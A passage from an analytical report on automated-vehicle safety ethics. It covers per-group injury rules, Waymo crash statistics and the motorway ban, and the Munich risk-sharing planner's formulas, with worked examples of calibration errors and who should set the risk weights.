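Results for a broad group can hide harm to a smaller one, since the rate for pedestrians as a whole may fall while the rate for children or wheelchair users rises. Testing many narrow groups can produce false alarms. If an analyst tests 20 groups whose risk has not changed, and each has a 2.5 per cent chance of looking significantly worse by luck, the chance that at least one will do so is about 40 per cent. Crash records may also fail to list a group separately. In the records behind *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, pedestrians had their own category, but collisions with cyclists and scooter riders came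 under "Multiple Vehicle Collision", so the rule could not be checked for cyclists from that category.

Miles driven are the easiest exposure to count, but they mix two things. The injury rate per mile is the number of encounters with the group per mile, $e_g$, multiplied by the probability of injury per encounter, $p_g$:

$$r_g=e_g\,p_g$$

A robotaxi fleet in a city centre might meet three times as many pedestrians per mile as the average car. If each encounter is half as dangerous, the fleet will injure 50 per cent more pedestrians per mile than the average car. It therefore breaks the rule if safety is measured per mile, but satisfies it if safety is measured per encounter. Encounters are the fairer unit for judging a predictor, but using them would require defining an encounter and counting encounters for human drivers as well.

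Risk per hour may matter most to a pedestrian, and it depends on the amount of traffic. If cheap robotaxis doubled the car miles in a district and cut pedestrian injuries per mile by 40 per cent, a pedestrian's hourly risk would rise by 20 per cent. Bonnefon and colleagues used person-hours in their cyclist example but described injuries per million kilometres as the most common measure of road safety, so they left the choice of measure open.

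The human baseline is just as unsettled. The average driver is sometimes drunk, tired or distracted, while UN and British rules use the stricter standard of a careful and competent driver. The experts warned against comparing automated cars in good weather or on motorways with human driving in all conditions. They also wanted automated cars compared with conventional cars that have the same modern safety equipment. Otherwise a developer could credit the automated driving system with preventing injuries that ordinary emergency braking would have prevented anyway.

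The result depends on the severity of the crashes counted, even over the same miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an early comparison by Kusano and colleagues over 7.1 million driverless miles. They found that Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury was 80 per cent below the human benchmark, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55 per cent below. Neither figure shows whether deaths have fallen, and data on deaths build up most slowly.

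### A large gain for most, a small loss for some

The group rule can forbid a fleet that would prevent a great many injuries. The following invented figures show injuries per 100 million miles:

| | Car occupants | Pedestrians | Cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 300 | 40 | 20 | 360 |
| Fleet A | 60 | 8 | 22 | 90 |
| Fleet B | 285 | 38 | 19 | 342 |

Fleet A prevents 270 injuries and Fleet B prevents 18, but only B is acceptable under the rule, because A results in two extra injured cyclists.

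Critics of this point to the deaths human drivers cause in the meantime. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complained in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that the public expects automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the human record. Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite an estimate that cars only 10 per cent safer than the average driver could save hundreds of thousands of lives, and they advise against raising expectations so high that adoption slows. People also move between groups. Someone who cycles to work may take a robotaxi home, so Fleet A could lower that person's risk over the year.

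The reply is that a passenger chooses to take the risk and gets a trip in return, while a cyclist beside the car does neither. Bonnefon and colleagues define injustice partly as imposing a burden on someone without adequate compensation, and their principle of dignity forbids sacrificing a person's basic rights for other social goods. The argument that people move between groups does not apply to a child who walks to school or anyone who cannot afford robotaxis.

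A weakness of this reply is that the pedestrians whom human drivers hit did not consent either. Fleet A would spare 32 of them, so keeping it off the road imposes a risk on pedestrians to protect the cyclists.

Usually, though, a developer has more options than running Fleet A unchanged or withdrawing it. The cars could slow down near cyclists or leave them more room until the cyclists' figure fell from 22 back to 20. Injuries to occupants could rise from 60 to as many as 300 as a result without making that group worse off than with human drivers. The larger the total gain in safety, the easier such a change is likely to be, and in most cases the rule would require the change rather than keep the fleet off the road. A conflict remains only if no adjustment works or if finding one takes years, and an absolute ban would then be hard to defend.

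The example also assumes that we know the injury rates. In practice, nobody could tell from 100 million miles of driving whether a rise from 20 injured cyclists to 22 reflected a higher risk, because chance alone typically moves a count of 20 up or down by four or five.

### Waymo's record by type of road user

Waymo has the largest driving record to which anyone can apply the rule. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026, according to company figures cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

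In a peer-reviewed study, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the first 56.7 million of those miles, up to January 2025, with human benchmarks for eleven types of crash. They reported 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 82 per cent fewer with cyclists, and the same reduction for motorcyclists. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

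Waymo has since published updated counts. The table compares them with the number of crashes the company would expect from human drivers over the same distance. The last column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated for this report from the counts, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

| Crashes with a reported injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
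|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 66 | 5 | 92% | 82 to 98% |
| Cyclist | 46 | 7 | 85% | 69 to 94% |
| Motorcyclist | 31 | 6 | 81% | 58 to 93% |
| Front-to-rear, between vehicles | 102 | 57 | 44% | 28 to 58% |

Waymo satisfies the rule for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, at least when injuries of any severity are counted per mile. The human benchmark is Waymo's own, but even if the true human rates were half as high, the upper limits of Waymo's rates for all three groups would still be below them. The smallest reduction is in front-to-rear crashes, which now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes and mostly affect people inside vehicles.

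The counts do not show whether every update has satisfied the rule, because they pool several years of driving, many software versions and different cities. A version that was less safe for cyclists for two months would barely change the total.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. It took driverless cars' crashes from federally required reports and human drivers' crashes from state police databases. According to Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*, the study covered 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and 222 billion human miles in the same four cities. Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people typically report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. Collision Repair Mag's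 *Autonomous Advancement* gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

These figures support Waymo's general claim, but they do not separate pedestrians or cyclists from other road users. The crash rate was not lower in Austin, but that city accounts for only about 6 per cent of Waymo's miles up to the end of 2025, so its rate probably rests on few crashes. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is difficult because driverless fleets and human drivers report crashes under different rules. David Harkey, the institute's president, said that the present system of data collection "isn't good enough" (Carrier Management, 2026).

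*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids part of the problem by comparing the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. If one type of crash falls faster than the total, its share of all crashes must shrink. The mix is consistent with the reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Kusano and colleagues found. But the method cannot show whether any group's risk has risen or fallen, because it doesn't measure crash rates.

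The IIHS study and the study by Kusano and colleagues both end before Waymo began carrying the public on motorways in November 2025. Waymo paused this service from May to July 2026, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) recounts, and suspended it again in November after further closed-lane incidents. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a motorway construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's motorways on 11 November, and Waymo extended the halt to its other markets.

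The department called the service an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). It cited repeated intrusions into places where people were working. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. The ban will last until the company shows that it has corrected the fault, but rides on city streets continue. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, described the ban as a firmer response than regulators had given before.

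Waymo's table does not list road workers separately, and none were injured in these incidents. The regulator acted on a measure of dangerous behaviour without waiting for injuries.

### How many miles a small group needs

A count of zero injuries only puts an upper limit on the risk, as with repeated encounters with one scene. If a fleet drives $N$ million miles without injuring anyone in a group, the group's true injury rate could still be as high as $-\ln 0.05/N\approx 3/N$ per million miles, at 95 per cent confidence.

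*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) recorded no events with motorcyclists. Zero events over 6 million miles, for example, would show only that the rate was below about 0.5 per million miles. The human benchmark in Waymo's later table is about 0.18 per million miles, assuming the table covers the 170.7 million miles to the end of 2025. A fleet nearly three times as dangerous to motorcyclists as human drivers could therefore also have recorded no events.

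For a smaller group the distances become very long. Suppose that human drivers injure wheelchair users at a rate of 0.01 per million miles, a figure chosen only for illustration. To show that it was no worse, a fleet would need

$$N=\frac{3}{0.01}=300\ \text{million miles}$$

without a single injury to a wheelchair user. Even a very good fleet might not manage this. If its true rate were 80 per cent below the human one, it would still expect 0.6 injuries over that distance, and its chance of having none would be about 55 per cent. After one injury, the required distance rises to about 474 million miles.

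Bonnefon and colleagues expected that conclusive injury statistics might take decades. Fernández Llorca and Gómez cited a 2016 calculation by Kalra and Paddock that they would take hundreds of millions or even billions of kilometres of driving. Waymo's driving has made these forecasts out of date for the most common injuries. The human benchmark is roughly 0.4 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles, so about 8 million miles without one would be enough to show a lower rate, and Waymo's fleet covers that distance in a few weeks. The forecasts still hold for deaths, for small groups of road users and for developers with few cars.

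Engineers who update a predictor need to know whether the new version is worse than the previous one, which is harder to establish than whether the fleet beats human drivers. Waymo's cars had five injury crashes with pedestrians in what was probably about 170 million miles. To have a roughly 84 per cent chance of detecting that an update had doubled this rate, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the company would need about 340 million miles of driving, enough to expect ten such crashes at the old rate. The fleet was driving 15 million miles a month or more in early 2026, so detecting the change could take almost two years, and people would be exposed to the worse version throughout.

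### Measures a prediction team can use

Even a quick answer on whether a group of road users had become less safe would not isolate the predictor's effect. A fleet may injure fewer cyclists because it has no drunk drivers, keeps to the speed limit or avoids certain streets. A cautious planner can also mask a poor predictor's errors for years.

Some injuries also have nothing to do with a forecast path. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that a cyclist who was badly hurt in San Francisco sued Waymo, claiming that a robotaxi had pulled over in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane and that a passenger had opened a door into her path. If she is right, her injury should count toward the injury rate for cyclists, but a better prediction of her movement might not have prevented it.

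A prediction team therefore needs proxy measures, and the expert group had already recommended some. Bonnefon and colleagues wanted developers to monitor near-collisions and the performance of individual functions, as well as deaths and injuries. They gave traffic light recognition, sudden braking and lane deviations as examples, but not prediction.

The group rule is easy to carry over to a predictor. Let $m_g$ be the share of cases in which the model fails to forecast, early enough for ordinary braking, that a member of group $g$ will enter the car's path. A new version passes if

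$$m_g^{\text{new}}\le m_g^{\text{old}}\qquad\text{for every group } g$$

Suppose the old version misses 1 per cent of such cyclists and the new one misses 2 per cent. In 5,000 recorded cases, the old version would miss about 50 and the new one about 100, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The team could find this difference before any car on the road ran the new software, whereas injury records might take years to show that the new version was worse.

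The test compares a predictor with its predecessor, not with human drivers, so it would preserve any inequality in the first version. It works only for groups with enough recorded cases. Halving $m_g$ may not halve injuries, because the planner may already compensate for some errors and not for others. Fernández Llorca and Gómez pointed to work calling for measures that track the full system's behaviour more closely.

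Someone must also set the confidence level at which a model's forecast counts as a warning. Fernández Llorca and Gómez discussed the same choice for pedestrian detection systems. A lower threshold means fewer missed pedestrians but more needless braking of the kind that contributed to the Zoox collisions. They argued that this is a policy decision as well as a technical one, because it involves weighing injuries to pedestrians against disturbance and danger to people in vehicles.

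## How ethical goal functions and the Munich planner weigh risk between road users

An automated car also trades the safety of some road users against that of others every time it picks a path. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of automated vehicles*, proposed that legislators write these trade-offs as a formula called an ethical goal function. The formula scores the possible outcomes of each action, and the vehicle chooses the action with the best expected score.

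Three of the five authors had served on the European expert group, and the paper takes up that group's question of when an automated vehicle may break traffic rules. The idea of a goal function came from a 2019 paper by Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester, who meant by it a mathematical approximation of human values. In its simplest form, the score of an action $a$ is

$$\text{score}(a)=\sum_{o}P(o\mid a)\,U(o)$$

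where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes. The legislature would fix $U(o)$, the value of each outcome. The probability $P(o\mid a)$ has to come from the car's prediction system, so the law could settle only half of the formula.

Aliman and Kester's own version also scores how an event unfolds over time, who acts and how observers see it. Such a function could count the fright caused by a car that drives slowly along the pavement past a café table, even if the car injures nobody.

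### Speeding and mounting the pavement

Reed and colleagues examined speeding and mounting the pavement, which are both normally illegal. They drew on a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which had 178 respondents. Some wanted an absolute ban on speeding because they thought any tolerance would become the new limit. Others would allow it for a few seconds, for instance to finish overtaking before an oncoming vehicle arrived. A majority accepted mounting the pavement as a last resort to avoid a collision. A small majority accepted it to let an emergency vehicle pass, and about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving.

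Reed and colleagues concluded that no list of rules could cover every case. They also doubted that a car could learn how to act from examples, because recorded driving contains few collisions and doesn't show why one action is better than another.

A car with a goal function would compare the speeds open to it, using inputs such as the collision risk at each speed, the road, the weather, the vehicle, and the presence and behaviour of other road users. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car is halfway past a lorry when an oncoming car appears. Keeping to the limit leaves a 0.004 chance of a collision with harm 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1. Speeding up cuts the chance to 0.001 but raises the harm to 0.9. Multiplying chance by harm gives an expected harm of 0.0032 at the limit and 0.0009 when speeding, so speeding up is better. If braking and dropping back behind the lorry had an expected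 harm of 0.0005, the car would do that instead. This partly answers the respondents who said that a driver should abandon any manoeuvre that requires speeding.

The calculation is the same for the pavement, but the largest uncertainty there may come from a person the car cannot yet detect, such as someone about to walk out of a shop.

The function would apply all the time, because Reed and colleagues thought nobody could define in advance which emergencies should switch it on. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) instead focused on exceptional situations in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*. They argued that in most ordinary situations, a car can meet the public's expectations of safety, mobility and obedience to the traffic code all at once.

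Under the 2021 proposal, a United Nations road safety forum would agree on the framework, and each country's transport minister would be accountable for the values in it. Governments would consult the public, test the function in simulation and revise it as evidence came in. Manufacturers could still make one car sportier than another within the function's limits. Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2023) repeated the proposal.

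Reed and colleagues did not write an ethical goal function, and they complained that ethicists, lawyers and legislators had not supplied one either. They reported that everyone who answered a poll at a 2021 European conference said safety should come before comfort and travel time. That ranking is too crude to guide driving, because a car that gave safety absolute priority would never move. A usable function must specify how much delay to accept for a given reduction in risk, and how to weigh one person's risk against another's.

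### Risk as probability times harm

*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, provides a working formula for sharing risk. The researchers' university, the Technical University of Munich, described the algorithm as the first ethical one to distribute risk fairly instead of making either/or choices (TUM, 2023).

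At each time step, the Munich planner generates many possible paths for the car and calculates the risk that each path creates for each road user. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity and keeps only those in the highest level that contains any. It then calculates a cost for each remaining path, and the car follows the one with the lowest cost until the next time step.

The risk to road user $i$ from path $u$ is the probability of a collision multiplied by its harm, at the moment when that product is largest:

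$$R_i(u)=\max_t\; p_i(u,t)\,H_i(u,t)$$

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path and places a two-dimensional normal distribution around each point on it. The calculation includes no other uncertainty, so it assumes that the car has detected everyone, located them correctly and will follow its own plan exactly. A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it poorly represents a person at the kerb who might either wait or walk.

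Harm runs from 0, for a collision that hurts nobody, to 1. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated it from US crash records as the probability of a serious injury, meaning level 3 or above on the standard medical scale. For road user $A$ in a collision with $B$:

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{m_B\,s}{m_A+m_B},\qquad H_A=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v_A-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Here $m$ is mass, $\Delta v_A$ is the sudden change in $A$'s velocity, and $s$ is the two road users' relative speed, which depends on their individual speeds and the angle at which they collide. The constants $c$ come from the crash records, with separate models for people in vehicles and for unprotected people. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The model therefore assigns nearly all the harm to the pedestrian without any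 special rule.

The model deliberately leaves out age, sex and quality of life. This prevents the planner from favouring a young pedestrian over an old one, but it also understates the harm to a frail 80-year-old, because the same impact usually injures them more.

### Five principles as formulas

The planner combines four principles in its risk cost and applies the fifth as a limit. For $n$ road users, including the car's occupants as one:

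$$J_B=\frac1n\sum_i R_i,\qquad J_E=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert$$

$$J_M=\big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma},\qquad J_R=\frac1n\sum_i r_iR_i$$

$$J_{\text{Risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

- Total risk, $J_B$, is the average risk across everyone in the scene.
- Equal treatment, $J_E$, is the average difference in risk between two road users.
- Protection of the worst off, $J_M$, is the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls. The exponent $\gamma\ge1$ reduces the term's influence, since it ignores probability.
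- Responsibility, $J_R$, removes part of a person's risk from the total if that person helped to create the danger. The factor $r_i$ lies between 0 and 1 and may not reach 1.

The last two formulas differ slightly in the preprint, which repeats $J_B$ where the text describes $J_R$ and does not divide $J_R$ by $n$. Without that division, in a scene with four road users, the risk to a person with $r_i=0.5$ would enter the cost with a factor of $\tfrac14-\tfrac12=-\tfrac14$. The planner could then lower the cost by endangering that person, which its designers expressly wanted to avoid.

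The fifth principle is a maximum acceptable risk, $R_{\max}$. The planner may choose a path that exceeds it only if no valid path exists. In the researchers' example, the car may not overtake a cyclist because overtaking is too risky and the car can stay behind. When valid paths exist, the planner adds terms for comfort and travel time to the risk term; otherwise it uses only the risk term.

According to a later paper by Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the planner takes some of these principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose one another. The formulas support the second point. Suppose a pedestrian faces a risk of 0.008 and the occupant faces none. With equal weights, the terms for total risk and equal treatment add up to $0.004+0.008=0.012$. A second path that adds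 a risk of 0.004 to the occupant and leaves the pedestrian's risk unchanged lowers the sum to $0.006+0.004=0.010$, so the planner selects it even though it makes nobody safer.

Philosophers call this levelling down. When all road users have $r_i=0$, however many there are, it cannot happen in this formula if $w_E$ is at most half of $w_B$. The published test used equal weights.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

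Geisslinger and colleagues tested three planners on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public benchmark for motion planners. Some were recordings of real traffic in the United States, Europe and China, and others were handcrafted to be dangerous. The selfish planner minimised only the risk to its own vehicle, and the standard planner ignored risk. The ethical planner used everything described above except responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car.

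The researchers compared the 100 highest risks in each group, since almost all the others were close to zero. Every group was safer under the planners that considered risk than under the standard planner. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner kept the car's own risk about the same and significantly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. They still faced more risk than the car's occupants because a collision harms them more.

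The simulated collisions gave weaker support. The ethical and selfish planners caused similar total harm to people outside the car, which the researchers attributed to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in the risk model.

The planner is designed to minimise the same risk values it is scored on, so the lower values mainly show that the optimisation works. Real injuries would also depend on errors the model leaves out, such as a cyclist the car never detects. The test also does not show whether the planner would satisfy the European group rule, because the planner balances risks within one scene, while the rule compares whole groups of road users over many miles.

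### A calibration error that changes the choice

Suppose a car can either keep its lane or swerve around a pedestrian near the edge of the road. Keeping the lane gives the pedestrian a 0.01 chance of a collision with harm 0.8, which is a risk of 0.008. Swerving gives the occupant a 0.02 chance of a collision with harm 0.3, which is a risk of 0.006. All other risks are zero. A planner that minimises total risk would swerve.

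Now suppose the predictor estimates the pedestrian's chance of a collision at 0.006 instead of 0.010. The calculated risk falls to 0.0048, and the car keeps its lane, although the pedestrian still faces the true risk of 0.008. The ethical principle and its weights haven't changed, but a calibration error has reversed the choice. The two options are tied at a probability of $0.006/0.8=0.0075$, so understating the probability by a little more than a quarter is enough to change the decision.

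A small error in the width of a normal distribution can produce this result. Suppose the pedestrian will be in the car's path if they end up more than 1 m closer to the road than predicted. The probability of this is 0.010 with a standard deviation of 43 cm and 0.006 with one of 40 cm. The displacement error of the most likely path is the same in both cases because it does not depend on the stated spread.

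A tester would need roughly 3,000 comparable encounters to tell a true rate of 0.010 from a stated 0.006 with reasonable confidence. The tester would also have to check whether each pedestrian entered the space the car would have occupied had it not braked, since braking prevents most of the collisions.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, used the same prediction network as the Munich planner and found that it often gave physically impossible forecasts, which were overconfident particularly in the first time steps. Whenever a forecast exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with one from a simple model that assumes constant speed and turning rate. They did not measure how often the network's probabilities were wrong or by how much.

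The planner's other principles respond differently to the error:

| Principle | Keep lane, correct forecast | Keep lane, wrong forecast | Swerve | Choice before and after the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 0.0040 | 0.0024 | 0.0030 | Swerve, then keep lane |
| Equal treatment | 0.0080 | 0.0048 | 0.0060 | Swerve, then keep lane |
| Worst off ($\gamma=1$) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Swerve both times |

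The wrong forecast does not change the term for protecting the worst off, because that term ignores probability. The term is also so much larger than the other two that, with equal weights and $\gamma=1$, it almost alone determines the result. The wrong forecast gives keeping the lane the lower combined cost only when $\gamma$ exceeds about 28. Equal weights are therefore a poor guide to how much influence each principle has.

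This is a limited defence against bad forecasts. A normal distribution never reaches zero, so in theory every pedestrian in the scene could be hit on every path. The planner therefore needs a probability cut-off below which it treats a collision as impossible, and whether a pedestrian falls below that cut-off still depends on the predictor. Whether the cap rules out a path also depends on the forecast. An $R_{\max}$ of 0.007 would rule out keeping the lane under the correct forecast but allow it under the wrong one.

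### Learning to stay within a risk limit

The Munich planner calculates the cost of its options while it drives. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used a similar cost to train a driver by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error in a simulator. Their agent, EthicAR, earned a reward for good driving but had to keep the expected sum of its future ethical costs, $D(\pi)$, below a limit $\eta$:

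$$\max_\pi \mathcal J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D(\pi)\le\eta$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, and $\mathcal J$ is its expected reward. The cost combined total risk, equal treatment and protection of the worst off, but left out the responsibility term. High-risk moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the training method replayed them more often than other moments.

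Li and Okhrin trained the agent on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's public recordings and tested it on 75 others. They compared an ethical version with a selfish version, which counted only the risk to its own car, and with a standard agent that had no risk cost.

| Agent | Limit $\eta$ | Risk to own car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
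| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

At the strictest limit, the selfish version cut the risk to others by 75 per cent compared with the standard agent, because avoiding a collision protects both parties. The ethical version cut it by 82 per cent. Most of the reduction therefore came from considering risk at all, and a smaller part from considering the risk to others. The ethical version also had a lower risk to its own car than the selfish version at the two stricter limits, but not at the limit of 1.0. Results varied about as much within each version as between the two, so the 75 scenarios are weak evidence for ranking them.

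In one scenario, the car followed a cyclist on a two-way road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard agent tried to overtake and left only a small gap, while the ethical agent, EthicAR, stayed behind. The results do not separate pedestrians and cyclists from other road users, or measure how well the system predicts pedestrian and cyclist movement. To calculate the risk cost, Li and Okhrin used a neural network to forecast the paths of other vehicles, but for pedestrians and cyclists they used the recorded future paths with random noise added. A deployed car would have no such recording, and its prediction errors would not be centred on the true path.

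The trained agent receives the current positions and speeds of nearby road users when it drives, but not their predicted paths. Whatever it has learned about their likely movements is encoded in its network, so an engineer who wanted to know why it kept its lane could not look up whether the pedestrian's estimated chance of a collision was 0.010 or 0.006.

### Risk from the other person's side

Tolksdorf and colleagues argued that planners calculate risk only from the automated vehicle's point of view. When an automated car leaves a slower vehicle's blind spot and pulls in ahead of it, the car may predict both vehicles' paths exactly, while the other driver doesn't know it is there. The driver's uncertainty makes the manoeuvre riskier for the driver than the car's forecast suggests.

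Each pair of road users had two risks. One used the car's uncertainty about the other road user, and the other used the car's estimate of how uncertain that road user was about the car. The egoistic planner minimised the first, the altruistic planner the second, and the collective planner their average. All three also had to follow a set route at a set speed.

The tests used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where lanes merge and 65 recorded on a US motorway. The researchers ran each scenario seven times, once with the egoistic planner and three times with each of the others, for low, moderate and high uncertainty among other road users. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective one raised the car's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. It slowed the car very little, and at T-junctions the car covered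 about 52 m on average under both planners. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk because it exposed the car to much more danger.

Tolksdorf and colleagues presented this partly as a correction to the Munich planner, which in their view ignores differences in uncertainty and severity. They are right about uncertainty but wrong about severity, because the Munich harm formula gives the lighter party the larger change in velocity and has a separate model for unprotected people.

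The benefit also depends on how uncertain other people are about the car, which the car cannot yet estimate well. Models of this uncertainty are at an early stage, so the researchers set its three levels by hand. In a merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when uncertainty was low and waited for a larger one when it was moderate or high. Accelerating is sensible if the other drivers have noticed the car. But if the same method wrongly concluded that a blind pedestrian, or one looking at a phone, was aware of the car, it would drive more assertively towards someone who needed more room. The scenarios did not test this because they concerned vehicles turning, merging and keeping lane.

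### Who sets the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues did not recommend values for the weights or the cap. They wanted all road users to settle these by social consensus, and they considered choice by individual users an important requirement. They planned to study users' preferences next.

Reed and colleagues rejected user choice in response to the "ethical knob", a control proposed by Contissa and colleagues in 2017 that would let the occupant choose an altruistic, impartial or egoistic car. They objected that an egoistic setting could kill a pedestrian whom another setting would have spared. They have the better argument about dividing risk between occupants and people outside the car, because the occupant gains from a choice in which the pedestrian has no say. Geisslinger and colleagues also noted that passengers have an incentive to prefer cars that protect them whatever the harm to others.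 User choice is easier to defend for comfort or travel time, provided that it doesn't raise anyone else's risk.

If no public body sets the weights, developers do so while tuning their software. Li and Okhrin's reward function deducts 10 points for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. These points illustrate how a software setting can weigh harm to one kind of road user against harm to another. They do not show how much the researchers value a pedestrian, because the separate limit on risk is there to protect people.

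Surveys are an obvious source of public preferences. The best known is the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which volunteers decided whom a car should hit when a collision was unavoidable. They tended to spare younger people over older ones and humans over animals, but their choices differed widely between cultures.

Such answers cannot be turned directly into weights for a planner, because volunteers compared outcomes, whereas a planner compares small probabilities of harm. Someone who would sacrifice one person to save two may still object to a particular way of sharing everyday risk. Many of the questions also depended on characteristics such as age, which the Munich planner excludes on principle. Even if a majority favoured sparing the young, that would not establish that a car should do so.

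Surveys by Krügel and Uhl address the problem more directly by asking how vehicles should distribute risk. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite this work as evidence that human drivers accept some risk to themselves for the benefit of others. Such surveys can show whether the public would accept a proposed weight and where countries disagree, but not whether a minority, such as wheelchair users, has a claim that the majority overlooked. People may also answer differently as passengers than as pedestrians.

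The cap is also hard to set. Geisslinger and colleagues suggested the safety of human drivers as a first guide, and expected the public to demand considerably safer driving than that. But human safety records give an average, and the cap applies to single manoeuvres. The human benchmark that Waymo's cars are compared with is about 0.4 pedestrian injury crashes per million miles. Assuming a city car passes ten pedestrians per mile, that is about $4\times10^{-8}$ crashes per encounter. A cap at that level would forbid many ordinary manoeuvres on a busy street, while a cap of 0.01 would never have applied in the lane-keeping example.

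A risk weight protects people only as well as the forecast it multiplies, even if the weight was chosen democratically. Suppose a legislature decided that a pedestrian's risk should count 1.25 times as much as an occupant's. A predictor that understated the pedestrian's collision probability by 20 per cent would cancel the extra protection exactly, since $1.25\times0.8=1$. The legislature would therefore also need to require calibration for pedestrians separately, because a predictor can be well calibrated on average and overconfident about one group.

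### The jaywalker's discount

The responsibility term lowers the weight of a person's risk when that person has broken the rules. The Munich planner calculates the area that each road user could reach physically and legally. If a possible collision lies outside that area because reaching it would break a traffic rule, the planner treats that road user as responsible. Geisslinger and colleagues left to future research how the size of the reduction would depend on the seriousness of the violation.

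Part of the case for the discount is fairness. In the swerve example, an occupant who has done nothing wrong takes on a risk of 0.006 because someone else stepped out. The researchers also worried that pedestrians would learn to walk in front of automated cars, knowing the cars would stop. The term also counts against motorised road users, who receive a small share of responsibility whatever they do because of the danger their mass creates.

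In the same example, a discount of $r=0.5$ lowers the pedestrian's weighted risk from 0.008 to 0.004, so a planner that minimises total risk keeps its lane. It does so for any discount above 0.25. The result for the pedestrian is the same as with the calibration error, but here it follows from a designer's choice.

Elaine Herzberg was crossing illegally when Uber's test car killed her in Tempe, and such a planner could have treated her as responsible. A car cannot tell a careless pedestrian from a child who does not know the rule or, as Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge, from someone running from an attacker. The discount is also doubtful as a deterrent, since it works only on people who know about it. The penalty for what the law treats as a minor offence is a higher chance of serious injury.

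Even with the discount, the pedestrian's full risk still counts towards equal treatment and the cap, and the full harm counts towards protection of the worst off. But whenever the car has a valid path, the planner weighs total risk against comfort and travel time as well as against other people's risk. A discount for jaywalking would then let the planner accept more risk to a pedestrian in exchange for a faster journey, which fairness to the occupant cannot justify. If the term is used at all, it should be only to divide a risk that someone must bear.

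## Legal and technical limits on what other road users are assumed to do

The Munich planner depends on accurate collision probabilities. Some engineers avoid this dependence by planning for everywhere a person could go, instead of predicting the most likely path. They set limits on how the person could move, calculate every position reachable within those limits, and allow the car only manoeuvres that keep clear of all of them. At a kerb with ten pedestrians, such a planner would slow the car in case all ten stepped out, even if nine of them were going to wait.

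The car will not drive into anyone if it detects everyone and nobody exceeds the limits it assumes for their behaviour. This guarantee does not cover a person who runs faster than the assumed maximum, but limits that nobody could exceed would bring traffic to a halt. Engineers and lawmakers use the phrase "reasonably foreseeable behaviour" for conduct that a system must allow for, even if it is unusual or unlawful.

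### From assumed limits to safe distances

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which engineers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017, converts assumed limits into distances. When one car follows another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

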